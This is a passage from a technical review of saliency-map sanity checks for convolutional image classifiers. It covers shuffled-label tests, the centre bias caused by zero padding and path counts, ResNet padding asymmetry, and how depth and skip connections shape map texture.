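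The shuffle has to happen once, before training. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) includes a check with random labels that change every epoch (one pass through the training images). Accuracy on those labels stayed at chance, because the network had no fixed labels to memorise.

Shuffling should also leave some labels correct by chance, as *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) explains. If every label had to be wrong, an image labelled "cat" would never show a cat, and a network could learn real information from that. With ten equally common classes, about one label in ten stays correct.

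Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on their two small networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST. The convolutional network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The images are 28×28 pixels in greyscale. The table shows their MNIST results.

| Method | Maps after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Input gradient, SmoothGrad | changed substantially |
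| Grad-CAM | changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Guided backpropagation | changed, but still gave most of the digit positive scores |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | many signs changed, but the digit stayed visible |

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) counts the methods in the first two rows as passing, and the other methods and Guided Grad-CAM as failing. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* reports a similar result for gradient times input in a larger network. A version of AlexNet memorised shuffled MNIST labels with more than 98 per cent accuracy, and its map still showed the digit 3.

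These conclusions mostly match those of the weight-randomisation test. The same objection about the task also applies, because a network that has memorised digits must have used their strokes, so a correct map would mark the strokes.

### What a network learns from shuffled labels

A network trained on shuffled labels is very different from an untrained one, though both are useless as classifiers. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) showed in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that training on random labels adapts the first layer to the statistics of the images.

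Take all the small patches that a first-layer filter sees, and let Σ_x be their covariance matrix, which records how the pixel values vary together. Its eigenvectors v_i are the patterns along which patches vary, such as smooth shading or an edge in some direction, and σ_i is the standard deviation of the patches along pattern i. Let Σ_w be the covariance matrix of the filters. The spread of the filters along the same pattern is then

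$$\tau_i = \sqrt{v_i^{\top}\,\Sigma_w\,v_i}$$

Filters drawn at random from the usual distributions have the same spread of weights, τ, along every image pattern. After training on random labels, τ depends on σ, the spread of the inputs along that pattern. In experiments by Maennel and colleagues, τ generally rose with σ and then fell, so the filters favoured some patterns over others. Maennel and colleagues also proved that, for normally distributed inputs, the covariance of the filter weights (Σ_w), averaged over training runs, has the same eigenvectors as the covariance of the inputs (Σ_x). They found approximately the same in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

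True labels had a similar effect on the first layer, probably because a 3×3-pixel patch contains almost no information about the label, whether the label is right or wrong.

To test whether these statistics matter, Maennel and colleagues drew new filters at random from the learned covariance and put them in an untrained network. The network then learned a new set of labels almost as fast as one already trained on random labels. A similar method applied to three convolutional layers raised test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31 to 40 per cent. Training on random labels also often sped up later training in VGG16 and ResNet18.

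The later layers became specialised to the memorised labels. In some settings, many of their units stopped activating when VGG16 was then trained on a new task, which slowed that training.

This matters for saliency maps because the input gradient at each position is a sum of first-layer filters, each multiplied by the signal backpropagated to it. If these signals are unrelated to the filters and as often negative as positive, the covariance of the sum is proportional to Σ_w. The map's texture would then follow the statistics of the training images even if the labels were meaningless. Real signals are not fully random, so this prediction is rough, but it is a reason to expect maps from shuffled-label networks to look different from those of untrained networks.

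Nie and colleagues found that each trained convolutional layer of VGG-16 removed more of the background from guided backpropagation maps, but they left the cause open. Training on shuffled labels could also settle this question. If a VGG-16 trained that way removed as much background, the cause would be training on photographs rather than learning what they show.

### Three states of one architecture

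Each architecture can therefore be in three states: with random weights, trained on shuffled labels, or trained on true labels.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights and shuffled labels | architecture | training on the images and memorising their labels |
| Shuffled labels and true labels | architecture, images, number of labels per class | whether the labels match the images |
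| Random weights and true labels | architecture | everything that training changes |

Suppose that m is some property of a map, such as its coarseness or the share of high scores near the middle, averaged over images and training runs. The total effect of training splits into two parts:

$$m_{\text{true}}-m_{\text{random}}=(m_{\text{shuffled}}-m_{\text{random}})+(m_{\text{true}}-m_{\text{shuffled}})$$

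To study architecture, one can compute the difference between, say, VGG and ResNet in each state:

$$D_s = m_{\text{VGG},\,s}-m_{\text{ResNet},\,s},\qquad s\in\{\text{random},\ \text{shuffled},\ \text{true}\}$$

If D is about the same in all three states, the difference comes from the design and persists after training with either shuffled or true labels. If D is near zero for random weights but appears with shuffled labels, the two architectures differ in how they adapt to the images or memorise them. If D appears only with true labels, they have probably learned to recognise the classes by different features. The weight-randomisation test skips the middle state, so it can't distinguish the last two cases.

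The separation is imperfect because memorising shuffled labels is itself a task. To give two photographs of dogs different labels, a network may have to rely on a background detail that a normal classifier would ignore. A difference between the maps for shuffled and true labels therefore reflects a change of task, not just the removal of one.

Two other kinds of experiment are easy to confuse with shuffling labels. The first feeds random or scrambled images to a trained network, which changes the input x but not the weights. The study of centre bias in the next section does this with random images. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* shuffled the pixels of its test images, and one Grad-CAM map changed from highlighting a cat's face to highlighting scattered spots.

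Training a network on chest X-rays or images of random pixels instead of photographs changes both the image statistics and the labels. Shuffling the labels changes only which label goes with which image.

### Memorising networks disagree with each other

Networks that have memorised the same shuffled labels can give very different outputs on new images. In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) trained a VGG13, a ResNet32 and two VGG11s with different random starts on CIFAR-10. They generated images that strongly activated each class in one VGG11 and compared the other networks' outputs on them. The outputs were very similar when the networks had been trained on true labels but very different when they had been trained on random labels, even between the two VGG11s.

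The agreement with true labels does not mean the networks' saliency maps would be alike. Gu and Tresp compared outputs on images chosen as strong examples of a class. Woerl and colleagues found that input gradients vary greatly between equally good networks.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 small convolutional networks on each kind of label and found the same contrast. The networks trained on random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they became increasingly confident while disagreeing more with each other.

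This complicates step 4 of the test. A low similarity between the maps for true and shuffled labels may only reflect how much shuffled-label networks differ among themselves. The test should therefore include several networks trained on the same shuffled labels, to measure how similar their maps are to each other. The same problem affects comparisons between architectures, since the maps of a VGG and a ResNet that memorised the same labels would probably differ about as much as those of two VGGs.

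It is also unclear which class the maps should explain. Attri and Guth found that the label a memorising network gives to a test image is effectively random, so its logit for "dog" has no particular connection with dogs. One way to avoid this problem would be to use training images whose labels happened to stay the same after the shuffle, because both networks would have learned to give them the same label. About 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would meet this condition.

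### Results on VGG, ResNet and DenseNet

No published study seems to have trained several of these architectures on fully shuffled labels from random starts and compared their maps with each other. Existing results on larger networks address narrower questions.

In *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions*, Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2023) ran the test on VGG-19 and the much smaller LeNet-5. They tested only their own saliency method, which passed.

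Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, used a VGG16-based detector that finds rubbish in underwater sonar images. They trained it on random class labels and inaccurate boxes until it reached 80 per cent mean average precision on the training set. Judging the maps by eye, they concluded that guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both passed the test, although for some objects only the strength and texture of the maps had changed. They did not run this test on their versions of the detector built on ResNet20, DenseNet121 and SqueezeNet.

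Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) come closest to comparing architectures in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. They trained VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and Xception, a relative of Inception, to detect the eye disease glaucoma. For each architecture, they trained five networks on overlapping parts of the data. They then retrained the networks after changing half the labels. A full shuffle would also change only about half the labels, because there are two classes of nearly equal size.

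For each map, the researchers kept the pixels with at least 75 per cent of the highest score and measured the share that fell in each of six sectors of the optic disc and in the background. They calculated the rank correlation between these shares before and after retraining. The correlation was modest for most methods. For guided backpropagation and Score-CAM, the median was close to or above 0.50 on ResNet50 and Xception, and guided backpropagation reached 0.75. With fully random weights, no correlation exceeded about 0.25 in absolute value.

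This might mean that maps from ResNet50 and Xception depend less on the labels, or only that they are more repeatable whatever the labels. With the other seven methods, these two architectures also had the most similar maps across their five normally trained networks. All the networks also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so the networks trained on true and changed labels shared features that neither had learned from the eye images. Sigut and colleagues don't give the training accuracy for the changed labels in their description of the test, so the networks may not have memorised them.

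The most recent studies with shuffled labels use them mainly to check accuracy. Na and Ahn (2026), in *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, trained ResNet-50 to classify knee fractures. The network memorised shuffled labels as completely as true ones, with training accuracies of 0.996 and 0.997 on their two-class task. On new patients, its balanced accuracy with shuffled labels was 0.491, where guessing gives 0.5. They computed Grad-CAM maps only for a network trained on true labels. *SliceMap* used shuffled labels similarly, with a network that classifies brain scans as male or female. Computing maps for the shuffled-label networks in such studies would take little extra work. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes the label test as well as the weight test.

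### Cost and memorising speed

On small images, the test is cheap. Attri and Guth trained their 20 random-label networks on CIFAR-10 in 90.8 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, or about four and a half minutes each. The true-label networks took 52.2 minutes in total. For a training set of n images, the number of epochs needed to reach 95 per cent training accuracy was close to

$$t_{95}(n)=a+\frac{b}{n}$$

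With their standard settings, a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones, and b was around 75,000 for both. On all 50,000 images, that comes to about 12 epochs for true labels and 36 for random ones.

Larger networks and images need much more computation. *Déjà Vu* (2018) made VGG and ResNet networks memorise up to 100,000 photographs, and its longest experiment took four days on four graphics processors of the time. VGG-16 generally memorised faster than the ResNets. Training on flipped or shifted copies of the images slowed memorisation, and Maennel and colleagues left such copies out because they give the network extra information about the images. A study that leaves them out for shuffled labels should also leave them out for true labels.

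Architectures may also need different training procedures to memorise at all. In *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021), VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 400 epochs in batches of 128 images, and ResNet101 for up to 600 epochs in batches of 512. Runs that failed to reach zero training error started again from new random weights. A difference between the saliency maps of two such networks could come from batch size or training length.

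Even with identical settings, no stopping point is neutral. If both networks stop at 95 per cent training accuracy, the slower one has had more updates, so its filters have had more time to adapt to the images. After the same number of epochs, one network may have memorised nearly all the labels while the other is still close to guessing. Gu and Tresp found that networks learning random labels make little progress at first and then improve quickly, so a few epochs can matter a great deal.

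A practical solution is to save each network throughout training and compare the maps both at equal accuracy and at equal numbers of updates. An architecture effect that appears in only one of these comparisons may be due to differences in how fast the architectures memorise labels. The true-label networks should also train for as long as the shuffled-label ones, since they would otherwise stop after about a third as many epochs.

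## Why do untrained convolutional networks mark the centre of the image?

An untrained convolutional network tends to score the middle of an image higher than the edge, whatever the image shows. A pixel at the edge has fewer paths through the network to the output than a pixel in the middle, so its gradient is usually smaller.

*When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces this centre bias to the architecture through ablations, which change one part of a network at a time. Zero padding and the growth of the receptive field from layer to layer both contributed. The bias appeared in networks with random weights, even when the input was random too. Vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of fully connected layers) largely lacked it.

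The paper suggests that this centre bias partly explains why some maps change little in the weight-randomisation test. If the maps from a trained network and a random one both highlight the centre, they will look somewhat alike even if they have nothing else in common.

### Counting paths across seven pixels

A small example shows where the bias comes from. Take a row of seven pixels, x₁ to x₇, and two convolutional layers with three weights each and no activation function:

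$$h_i=\sum_{a=-1}^{1}w_a\,x_{i+a},\qquad y_j=\sum_{b=-1}^{1}v_b\,h_{j+b},\qquad S=\sum_{j=1}^{7}y_j$$

Zero padding sets x₀, x₈, h₀ and h₈ to zero. The logit S is the sum of the outputs, which equals global average pooling up to a constant factor.

A unit in the middle of the hidden row feeds three outputs, so the gradient of S with respect to that unit is v₋₁ + v₀ + v₁. The first unit, h₁, feeds only y₁ and y₂, so its gradient is v₋₁ + v₀. If all the weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected square of a sum of them is the number of weights in the sum. The expected squared gradients along the hidden row are therefore 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2.

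The step from the hidden row to the pixels works the same way. Because the weights w are independent of each other and of the second layer, the cross terms average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_k}\Big)^{2}\right]=\sum_{a=-1}^{1}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_{k-a}}\Big)^{2}\right]$$

Positions outside the row count as zero. The first pixel gets 2 + 3 = 5, the second 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 and the third 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Each further layer repeats this addition, so every number in the table is the sum of the number above it and that number's neighbours.

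| Layers | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |
| 4 | 35 | 61 | 75 | 79 | 75 | 61 | 35 |

With one layer, all but the outermost pixels have the full value, but with three layers only the middle pixel has the full 27. The edge value also drops from 67 per cent of the middle value with one layer to 44 per cent with four.

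The same numbers count the paths from each pixel to the output. In a two-dimensional image, the counts for row and column multiply, so after two layers a corner pixel has 25 paths and a central one has 81. The contrast is milder in a map of absolute gradients, because the typical gradient is proportional to the square root of the number of paths. In the corner it is 5/9 of its value in the centre.

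The gradient of a linear network is the same for every input, so a photograph and random noise should give the same bias. *¶ILCRO* (2020) proves more generally that most conventional convolutional networks favour some pixels over others because of their design. According to the paper, untrained networks concentrate on the centre and on other places that the layout determines, then learn during training to use the periphery when the task requires it.

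The ratios are averages over many random draws of the weights. In a single draw, a kernel's three weights might nearly cancel, making the gradients weaker in the middle than at the border. Measuring the bias therefore requires more than one random network per architecture.

### How far the border effect reaches

The last stage of ResNet-50 resembles the seven-pixel example because it has a 7×7 grid and, in the common version, two 3×3 convolutions of stride 1. Each cell covers 32×32 pixels of the photograph, so a shortfall two cells deep affects a 64-pixel border on every side, not counting the effect of earlier stages.

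Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues, in *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* (2021), give a formula for the distance from the border at which the shortfall ends. If layer i has kernel width k, padding p and stride s, and its kernel has no gaps between the weights, the distance is

$$E=\sum_{i}(k_i-p_i-s_i)\prod_{j<i}s_j$$

A pixel has the full number of paths only if it is far enough from the border. Each 3×3 convolution with stride 1 and one pixel of padding increases the required distance by the product of all earlier strides, so late layers add much more than early ones. The total is 90 pixels for VGG-16, 118 for VGG-19, 180 for ResNet-50 and about 450 for ResNet-101. The centre of a 224-pixel photograph is 112 pixels from the border, so VGG-16 is the only one of the four in which any pixel has the full number of paths.

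However, E exaggerates the practical effect, because the outer part of the shortfall is tiny. If we carry the count through VGG-19 and treat each pooling layer as equally likely to pick either of two neighbours, a pixel 30 pixels from the left edge gets about three quarters of the maximum, and one 60 pixels from the edge gets about 98 per cent. The architecture of VGG-19 therefore produces something closer to a dim frame around a flat interior than to a bright spot in the middle.

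Skip connections should weaken the effect, since they carry the gradient straight back to the same position, so none of it leaves the image by that route. If each layer in the example has a skip connection and the weights have variance 1/3, both routes carry equal amounts on average. The two-layer ratios become 26, 35, 36, 36, 36, 35, 26, and the edge pixel has 72 per cent of the middle value, compared with 56 per cent in the plain chain. A ResNet's border effect should therefore reach further into the image than VGG's but be weaker for its number of layers. The balance between reach and strength depends on the scale of the random weights, so two studies that initialise ResNets differently could measure different amounts of centre bias.

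### Bell-shaped receptive fields

This border effect is different from a better-known result about single units, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how much each pixel affects one unit in the centre of the output grid. They set the gradient to 1 at that unit and 0 at all the others, then passed it back to the image.

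In the seven-pixel example, the path counts for the middle output y₄ are 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. With more layers this shape approaches a Gaussian bell. After n layers with kernels of width k, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

For 20 layers of 3×3 kernels, the bell's standard deviation σ is about 3.7 pixels, while the full receptive field is 41 pixels wide. The bell widens with the square root of the depth, but the full field widens in proportion to the depth, so units in a deep network depend mostly on a small central part of their receptive fields. Luo and colleagues showed that the variance of the gradient has the same shape when the weights are random. ReLU changes this variance only by a constant factor, assuming that the activations are symmetric around zero and that their on-off pattern is independent of the gradients from the layers above. In simulations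 with random weights, the shape was nearly Gaussian.

But each unit has its own bell, centred on that unit, and a classifier that averages over the grid adds these bells up. In the example, y₁ contributes 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, y₂ contributes 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, and so on. Added position by position, the seven rows give 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5. The total is level away from the border and falls near it, because the units that would have supplied the missing parts would lie outside the image.

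The saliency map of a single output unit, such as one detection in an object detector, should therefore peak at that unit's position. For an image classifier, a wider receptive field causes centre bias only by letting the border affect more of the interior.

### Zero padding compared with what?

Blaming zero padding for the bias can mislead, because the bias is much worse with no padding at all. Without padding, the seven pixels shrink to five hidden units and three outputs, and the counts change as follows:

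| Padding | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Zeros | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Circular | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Circular padding fills the space beyond the left edge with values from the right edge, and vice versa, so no pixel is near a border. However, it also places unrelated parts of the image side by side, such as sky and grass. An ablation that deletes the padding and one that replaces it with circular padding would lead to opposite conclusions about whether zero padding creates centre bias.

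Mirror padding, which repeats the values at the edge, also gives every pixel an equal number of paths. According to the 2021 paper, however, the paths at the border use some weights more than others. With one layer and summed outputs, the gradient of the first pixel is 2w₋₁ + w₀, whose expected square is 5, compared with 3 for pixels further in. In an untrained network with global average pooling, mirror padding might therefore replace a dim border with a bright one, so circular padding is the cleaner control.

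The path counts also explain the two exceptions in the ICML paper, the multilayer perceptron and the vision transformer, because neither design gives edge pixels fewer connections. In a multilayer perceptron, every pixel connects to every unit of the first hidden layer. A vision transformer's patches usually don't overlap, and its attention layers connect each patch to all the others.

### A centre that is off-centre

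In ResNets, the favoured region may not be exactly in the middle. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) counted the paths from each pixel to the last convolutional layer in VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They did this by setting every weight to 1 and computing the gradient of the layer's sum. The resulting map for ResNet-50 was symmetric when the image was 257×257 pixels. At 256×256, pixels at the bottom and right had fewer paths, and the centre of the map moved up and to the left.

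The cause is a column of zero padding that the network never uses. Take a row of 224 values with one zero added at each end, which makes 226. A window of width 3 that moves in steps of 2 starts at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, and last covers positions 223 to 225, so it includes the zero on the left but never the one on the right. ResNets shrink their input five times in this way, and they use the padding on both sides every time only if the input width is one more than a multiple of 32, such as 225. At the standard ImageNet width of 224, the padding on the right goes unused at all five steps.

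VGG shrinks its feature maps with unpadded 2×2 pooling, which divides the image evenly when its side is a multiple of 32. The usual image size of 224 pixels is such a multiple, so at that size an untrained VGG should have a symmetric bias and an untrained ResNet a lopsided one.

Training can preserve the asymmetry, because the filters adapt to it. In ResNets trained at 224 pixels, some of the average filters near the downsampling layers were clearly lopsided, and retraining at 225 pixels made them much more even. Retraining also raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points in all five networks tested (four ResNets and a MobileNet). VGG-16's filters stayed mostly symmetric even at 225 pixels, the size that doesn't suit it. Researchers who find that ResNet maps lean to the upper left could repeat the comparison at 225 pixels before attributing the lean to a more fundamental feature of the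 architecture.

### Photographs also have objects in the middle

People tend to centre what they photograph, so a network could learn to favour the middle from its training data. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (Szabó and Horváth, 2021) reports that objects in MS-COCO, a large dataset with a box drawn around each object, are concentrated in the middle of the image and rare at the edges. In MNIST, every digit is centred on a black background.

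To measure the consequences, Szabó and Horváth pasted MNIST digits onto ImageNet backgrounds and trained U-nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, to find and classify them. Some networks were trained on images with digits only near the centre and others on images with digits only near the edges, with five networks per condition. All digits were within the frame. The last row of the table comes from a companion experiment with circular padding and a narrower central region.

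| Padding | Digits in training | Test loss, digits in the centre | Test loss, digits at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | centre only | 0.0004 | 6.97 |
| Zeros | edges only | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Circular | centre only | 0.0006 | 0.0017 |

The networks failed badly only when they used zero padding and were trained on centred digits. Zero-padded networks trained on centred digits also produced very different input-gradient maps when the digit moved to the edge, while those trained on digits at the edges did not. The large differences disappeared with circular padding.

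The training data and the padding can therefore both contribute to a trained network's preference for the centre. Data with centred objects can teach this preference only if the network has information about position, which zero padding provides. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) also concludes from randomisation tests that networks get absolute position from zero padding. The paper notes that the regions marked as most salient tend to lie near the centre, and that cropping an image moves the most salient region although the visual features haven't changed. A fully connected head like VGG's is another possible source of position information, because it has separate weights for every position.

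Szabó and Horváth also tested three familiar architectures on ImageNet, with 100 photographs that they shifted by hand until the object touched the border.

| | Zero padding, ordinary images | Zero padding, object at the border | Circular padding, object at the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.8% | 7% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.1% | 5% | 65% |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.1% | 3% | 68% |

These figures are weaker evidence than the U-net results. The shift wrapped each photograph around, so whatever left on one side came back on the other. To a network with circular padding, such an image is almost the same as the original, so its good score is close to guaranteed. For the networks with zero padding, the wrapping puts a hard seam through the picture. Szabó and Horváth argue that the seam isn't to blame, because smaller shifts also produce one and barely changed the predictions. The three architectures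 can't be ranked on this test either, because the gap between 7 and 3 per cent is only four photographs.

### Moving the object or removing it

Another possible explanation is that untrained networks' maps mark objects, which happen to be in the centre. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* reports that a network with random weights can locate objects surprisingly well, and attributes this to a built-in tendency to focus on them. But a map that always marked the centre would also locate most objects in ordinary photographs. The same doubt applies to Cohen and Gilmore's untrained network, whose gradient favoured the digit, because MNIST digits are always centred.

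The explanations predict different results once the object moves or disappears:

| Test | Bias from the architecture | Bias from the training data | Attention to objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, noise image | middle | no preference | no preference |
| Random weights, object in a corner | middle | no preference | corner |
| Trained weights, noise image | middle | middle | no preference |

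The results in *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* fit the first column. Random networks kept their centre bias under random inputs, where neither training data nor an object could have caused it. For the second test, the paper introduces a corner-shift benchmark and a Center-Shift Index, which measure how the distribution of scores changes when the object moves. Training shifted the scores partly towards the object, while in random networks the architecture remained the main influence on them.

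This doesn't rule out that untrained networks also respond to objects. An object with strong texture on a plain background might raise the scores around it without outweighing the bias towards the middle. In a benchmark with objects in the centre, the two effects would add together.

How the object is moved also matters. *AIM* (2025), which trains networks to produce their own masks, checked for centre bias by cropping bird photographs off-centre. But a crop can remove the bird's body and leave only its legs, so the map may change because of the missing body rather than the new position. Wrapping the image keeps all the pixels but adds a seam. Pasting the object onto a new background, as Szabó and Horváth did with their digits, avoids both problems but makes the images less natural.

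Feeding noise or a blank image to a trained network reveals a bias that the content of photographs would hide, though it can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training data, as the last row of the table shows. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh and colleagues gave an all-zero image to a trained traffic-light detector. The feature maps, which should have been uniform, had lines along the borders that grew thicker in later layers. A clearly visible traffic light inside the affected band got a detection score of 7 per cent, and shifting the scene up or down made it detectable again. With mirror padding, the average feature maps for random images were largely uniform.

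Grad-CAM builds its maps from feature maps like these, so the bias can enter through the forward pass as well as the gradient. In the seven-pixel example, with independent noise in the pixels, the expected squares of the outputs are again in the ratio 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5.

*AdaSpot* (2026) compares versions of a sports-video system that were trained on the same data and differ only in padding. The system spots brief events, using a saliency map to choose which part of each frame to examine in high resolution. When trained on tennis with zero padding, it had weaker activations near the borders and avoided choosing regions there, even when the ball was in them. With padding that repeats the edge values, this did not happen in any experiment or with any random seed.

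## How do depth, skip connections and downsampling change a map's texture?

The architecture affects a map's texture as well as its bright spots. A map may look like a line drawing, fine speckle, a regular grid or a few soft blobs. Much of this texture comes from the arithmetic of the layers and is present before any training. The effect of depth is the least certain, because theory about untrained networks and measurements on trained ones suggest different effects.

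### Edges from a single filter

To see why saliency maps so often trace outlines, Adebayo and colleagues worked out the input gradient of a very small network. It slides one 3×3 filter over a grey image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. If (w∗x)ᵢⱼ is the filter's response at position (i, j), the score and its gradient away from the border are

$$S=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big),\qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i-k,\,j-l}\;w_{kl}$$

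where a is 1 at positions with a positive response and 0 elsewhere. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In a flat part of the image they are all on or all off, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. Near an edge some are on and some off, and the gradient changes.

A row of six pixels with a step in the middle shows this. The filter is (−1, 0, 1), which subtracts the left neighbour from the right one, and the padding is zero.

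| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter response | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit on (a) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the two units at the step are on, so the score is (x₄ − x₂) + (x₅ − x₃), and its gradient is nonzero only at the four inputs around the step.

This result assumes that ReLU has slope 0 at exactly zero, as common software does. Adebayo and colleagues set that slope to 1 in their formula. The units in the flat parts would then also be on, and the gradient would be −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, which is zero at the step. The choice hardly matters for photographs, where a response of exactly zero is rare.

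Even a random, untrained filter can produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues applied the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation to this kind of network with a random filter, and found that the methods acted like edge detectors. The gradient of a random linear model, by contrast, is white noise unrelated to the image. The outlines come from applying the same filter everywhere and then setting some of its responses to zero.

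Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. One complication is that adding up the responses gives every position the same signal on the way back. If the signal δ differs between positions, the gradient of the row becomes

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\delta_{i-k}\,a_{i-k}\,w_k$$

and even a flat region gets an uneven gradient. VGG's fully connected head produces uneven signals of this kind, since it has separate weights for every position. Global average pooling gives all positions in a feature map the same signal, so outlines should survive more easily in an untrained ResNet, at least until depth and downsampling disturb them.

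### Gradients at two different inputs

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how much an untrained network's gradient changes from one input to another. They began with networks that take a single number as input, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk, but with 24 layers it jumped about like white noise. A 50-layer network with skip connections fell in between.

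The gradient is a sum over all paths from input to output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, but only if every unit along it is on. Because the weights are random, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar gradients only to the extent that the same paths are on for both.

Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input turns on half the units in a layer, and that a quarter are on for both. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is

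$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L}=\frac{1}{2^L}$$

A skip connection adds a route that is always on. With the usual scaling of the weights, each block multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1, one part for the skip connection and one for the block's own layers. It multiplies the covariance by only 1 + ½, so the correlation is

$$\left(\frac{1+\tfrac12}{1+1}\right)^{L}=\left(\frac34\right)^{L}$$

The correlation still falls exponentially. Batch normalisation slows the fall a great deal, because each block then adds about the same amount to a growing sum, so later blocks change the gradient less. The correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers and β scales down each block's output. For 100 layers, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1 with β = 1 and 0.7 with β = 0.1. In a plain network of that depth, it is practically zero.

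Taken literally, the formulas give a correlation of 0.00003 for VGG-16, which has 15 ReLU layers, and about 0.25 for ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks with skip connections. But the figure for VGG-16 is probably far too low. The original VGG has no batch normalisation, and Balduzzi and colleagues found that in such networks the share of units that are on for both inputs rises with depth. In very deep networks of this kind, most units end up either on for every input or off for every input, and such units don't make the gradient jump.

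The proofs cover fully connected networks, but the experiments also included convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, all with batch normalisation. Without skip connections, the similarity between the gradients of different photographs quickly disappeared as depth increased, but with them it was still visible at 50 layers.

### What this predicts for VGG and ResNet

The theory compares the same pixel across two images, but speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one map. If moving the image by one pixel doesn't change the network's score, the map moves with the image, so comparing two neighbouring pixels is the same as comparing one pixel before and after the move.

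A one-pixel move leaves most units as they were. Suppose a share p of the units that are on stay on. The correlation is then pᴸ in a plain network and ((1 + p)/2)ᴸ in one with skip connections but no batch normalisation. With p = 0.95 and L = 15 layers, the correlations are 0.46 and 0.68. An untrained plain network should therefore have more speckled maps than one with skip connections, but the two correlations differ by a much smaller factor than 0.00003 and 0.25 do. VGG and ResNet meet the condition only approximately, because of their strides and borders and, in VGG, the head.

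The theory also predicts that SmoothGrad should change a plain network's map more. Averaging n gradients that have a correlation of ρ with each other leaves

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

of their typical size. For 50 copies this is 14 per cent if ρ = 0 and 51 per cent if ρ = 0.25.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, describe the same averaging in terms of frequencies, meaning how rapidly the score ripples as a pixel's value changes, not how fine the patterns across the image are. Suppose the score contains a ripple, 0.01 sin(100x), where x is one pixel's value. The ripple moves the score by at most 0.01, but its derivative, cos(100x), ranges from −1 to 1. A slower ripple of the same height, 0.01 sin(10x), has a derivative no larger than 0.1. Taking the gradient therefore magnifies the fastest ripples most. Adding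 noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the pixel's value and averaging removes 99 per cent of the fast ripple but only 4 per cent of the slow one.

### Trained networks

Balduzzi and colleagues expected the jumps in the gradient to become less severe during training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how grainy the maps of trained networks are. They split each input-gradient map into spatial frequencies, from broad patches to pixel-sized speckle, and calculated the average frequency.

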